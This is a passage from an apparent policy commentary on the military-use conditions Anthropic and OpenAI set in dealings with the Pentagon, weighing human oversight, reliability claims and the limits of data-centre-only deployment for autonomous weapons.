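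The Pentagon is right that elected governments, not companies, should decide defence policy, and an army needs to know that a supplier won't withdraw a product during an operation. But Anthropic was making a claim about its own product's reliability, much as a rope manufacturer may refuse to certify a rope for loads it has never tested. If the claim is correct, a general's authority to order the use doesn't make the model more reliable. It would be fairest to settle such limits before the purchase, so that the army can go elsewhere if it disagrees.

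Anthropic set reliability and human oversight as conditions. It did not include dignity, since Amodei's objection would disappear if the models became good enough. Its line also didn't cover decision-support systems, so a person could still approve targets without properly checking a list that Claude had helped draw up.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. According to the terms it published, the Pentagon may not use its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That condition depends on rules the government can change, and current American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI also pointed to a second safeguard: its models would run only in data centres, not on weapons. This is closer to a physical limit, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive instructions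 from a data centre. The arrangement therefore rules out using the models to control drones without a link, which is the use for which armies most want autonomy. When the link works, a model could still choose the drone's targets unless somebody enforced the written terms.
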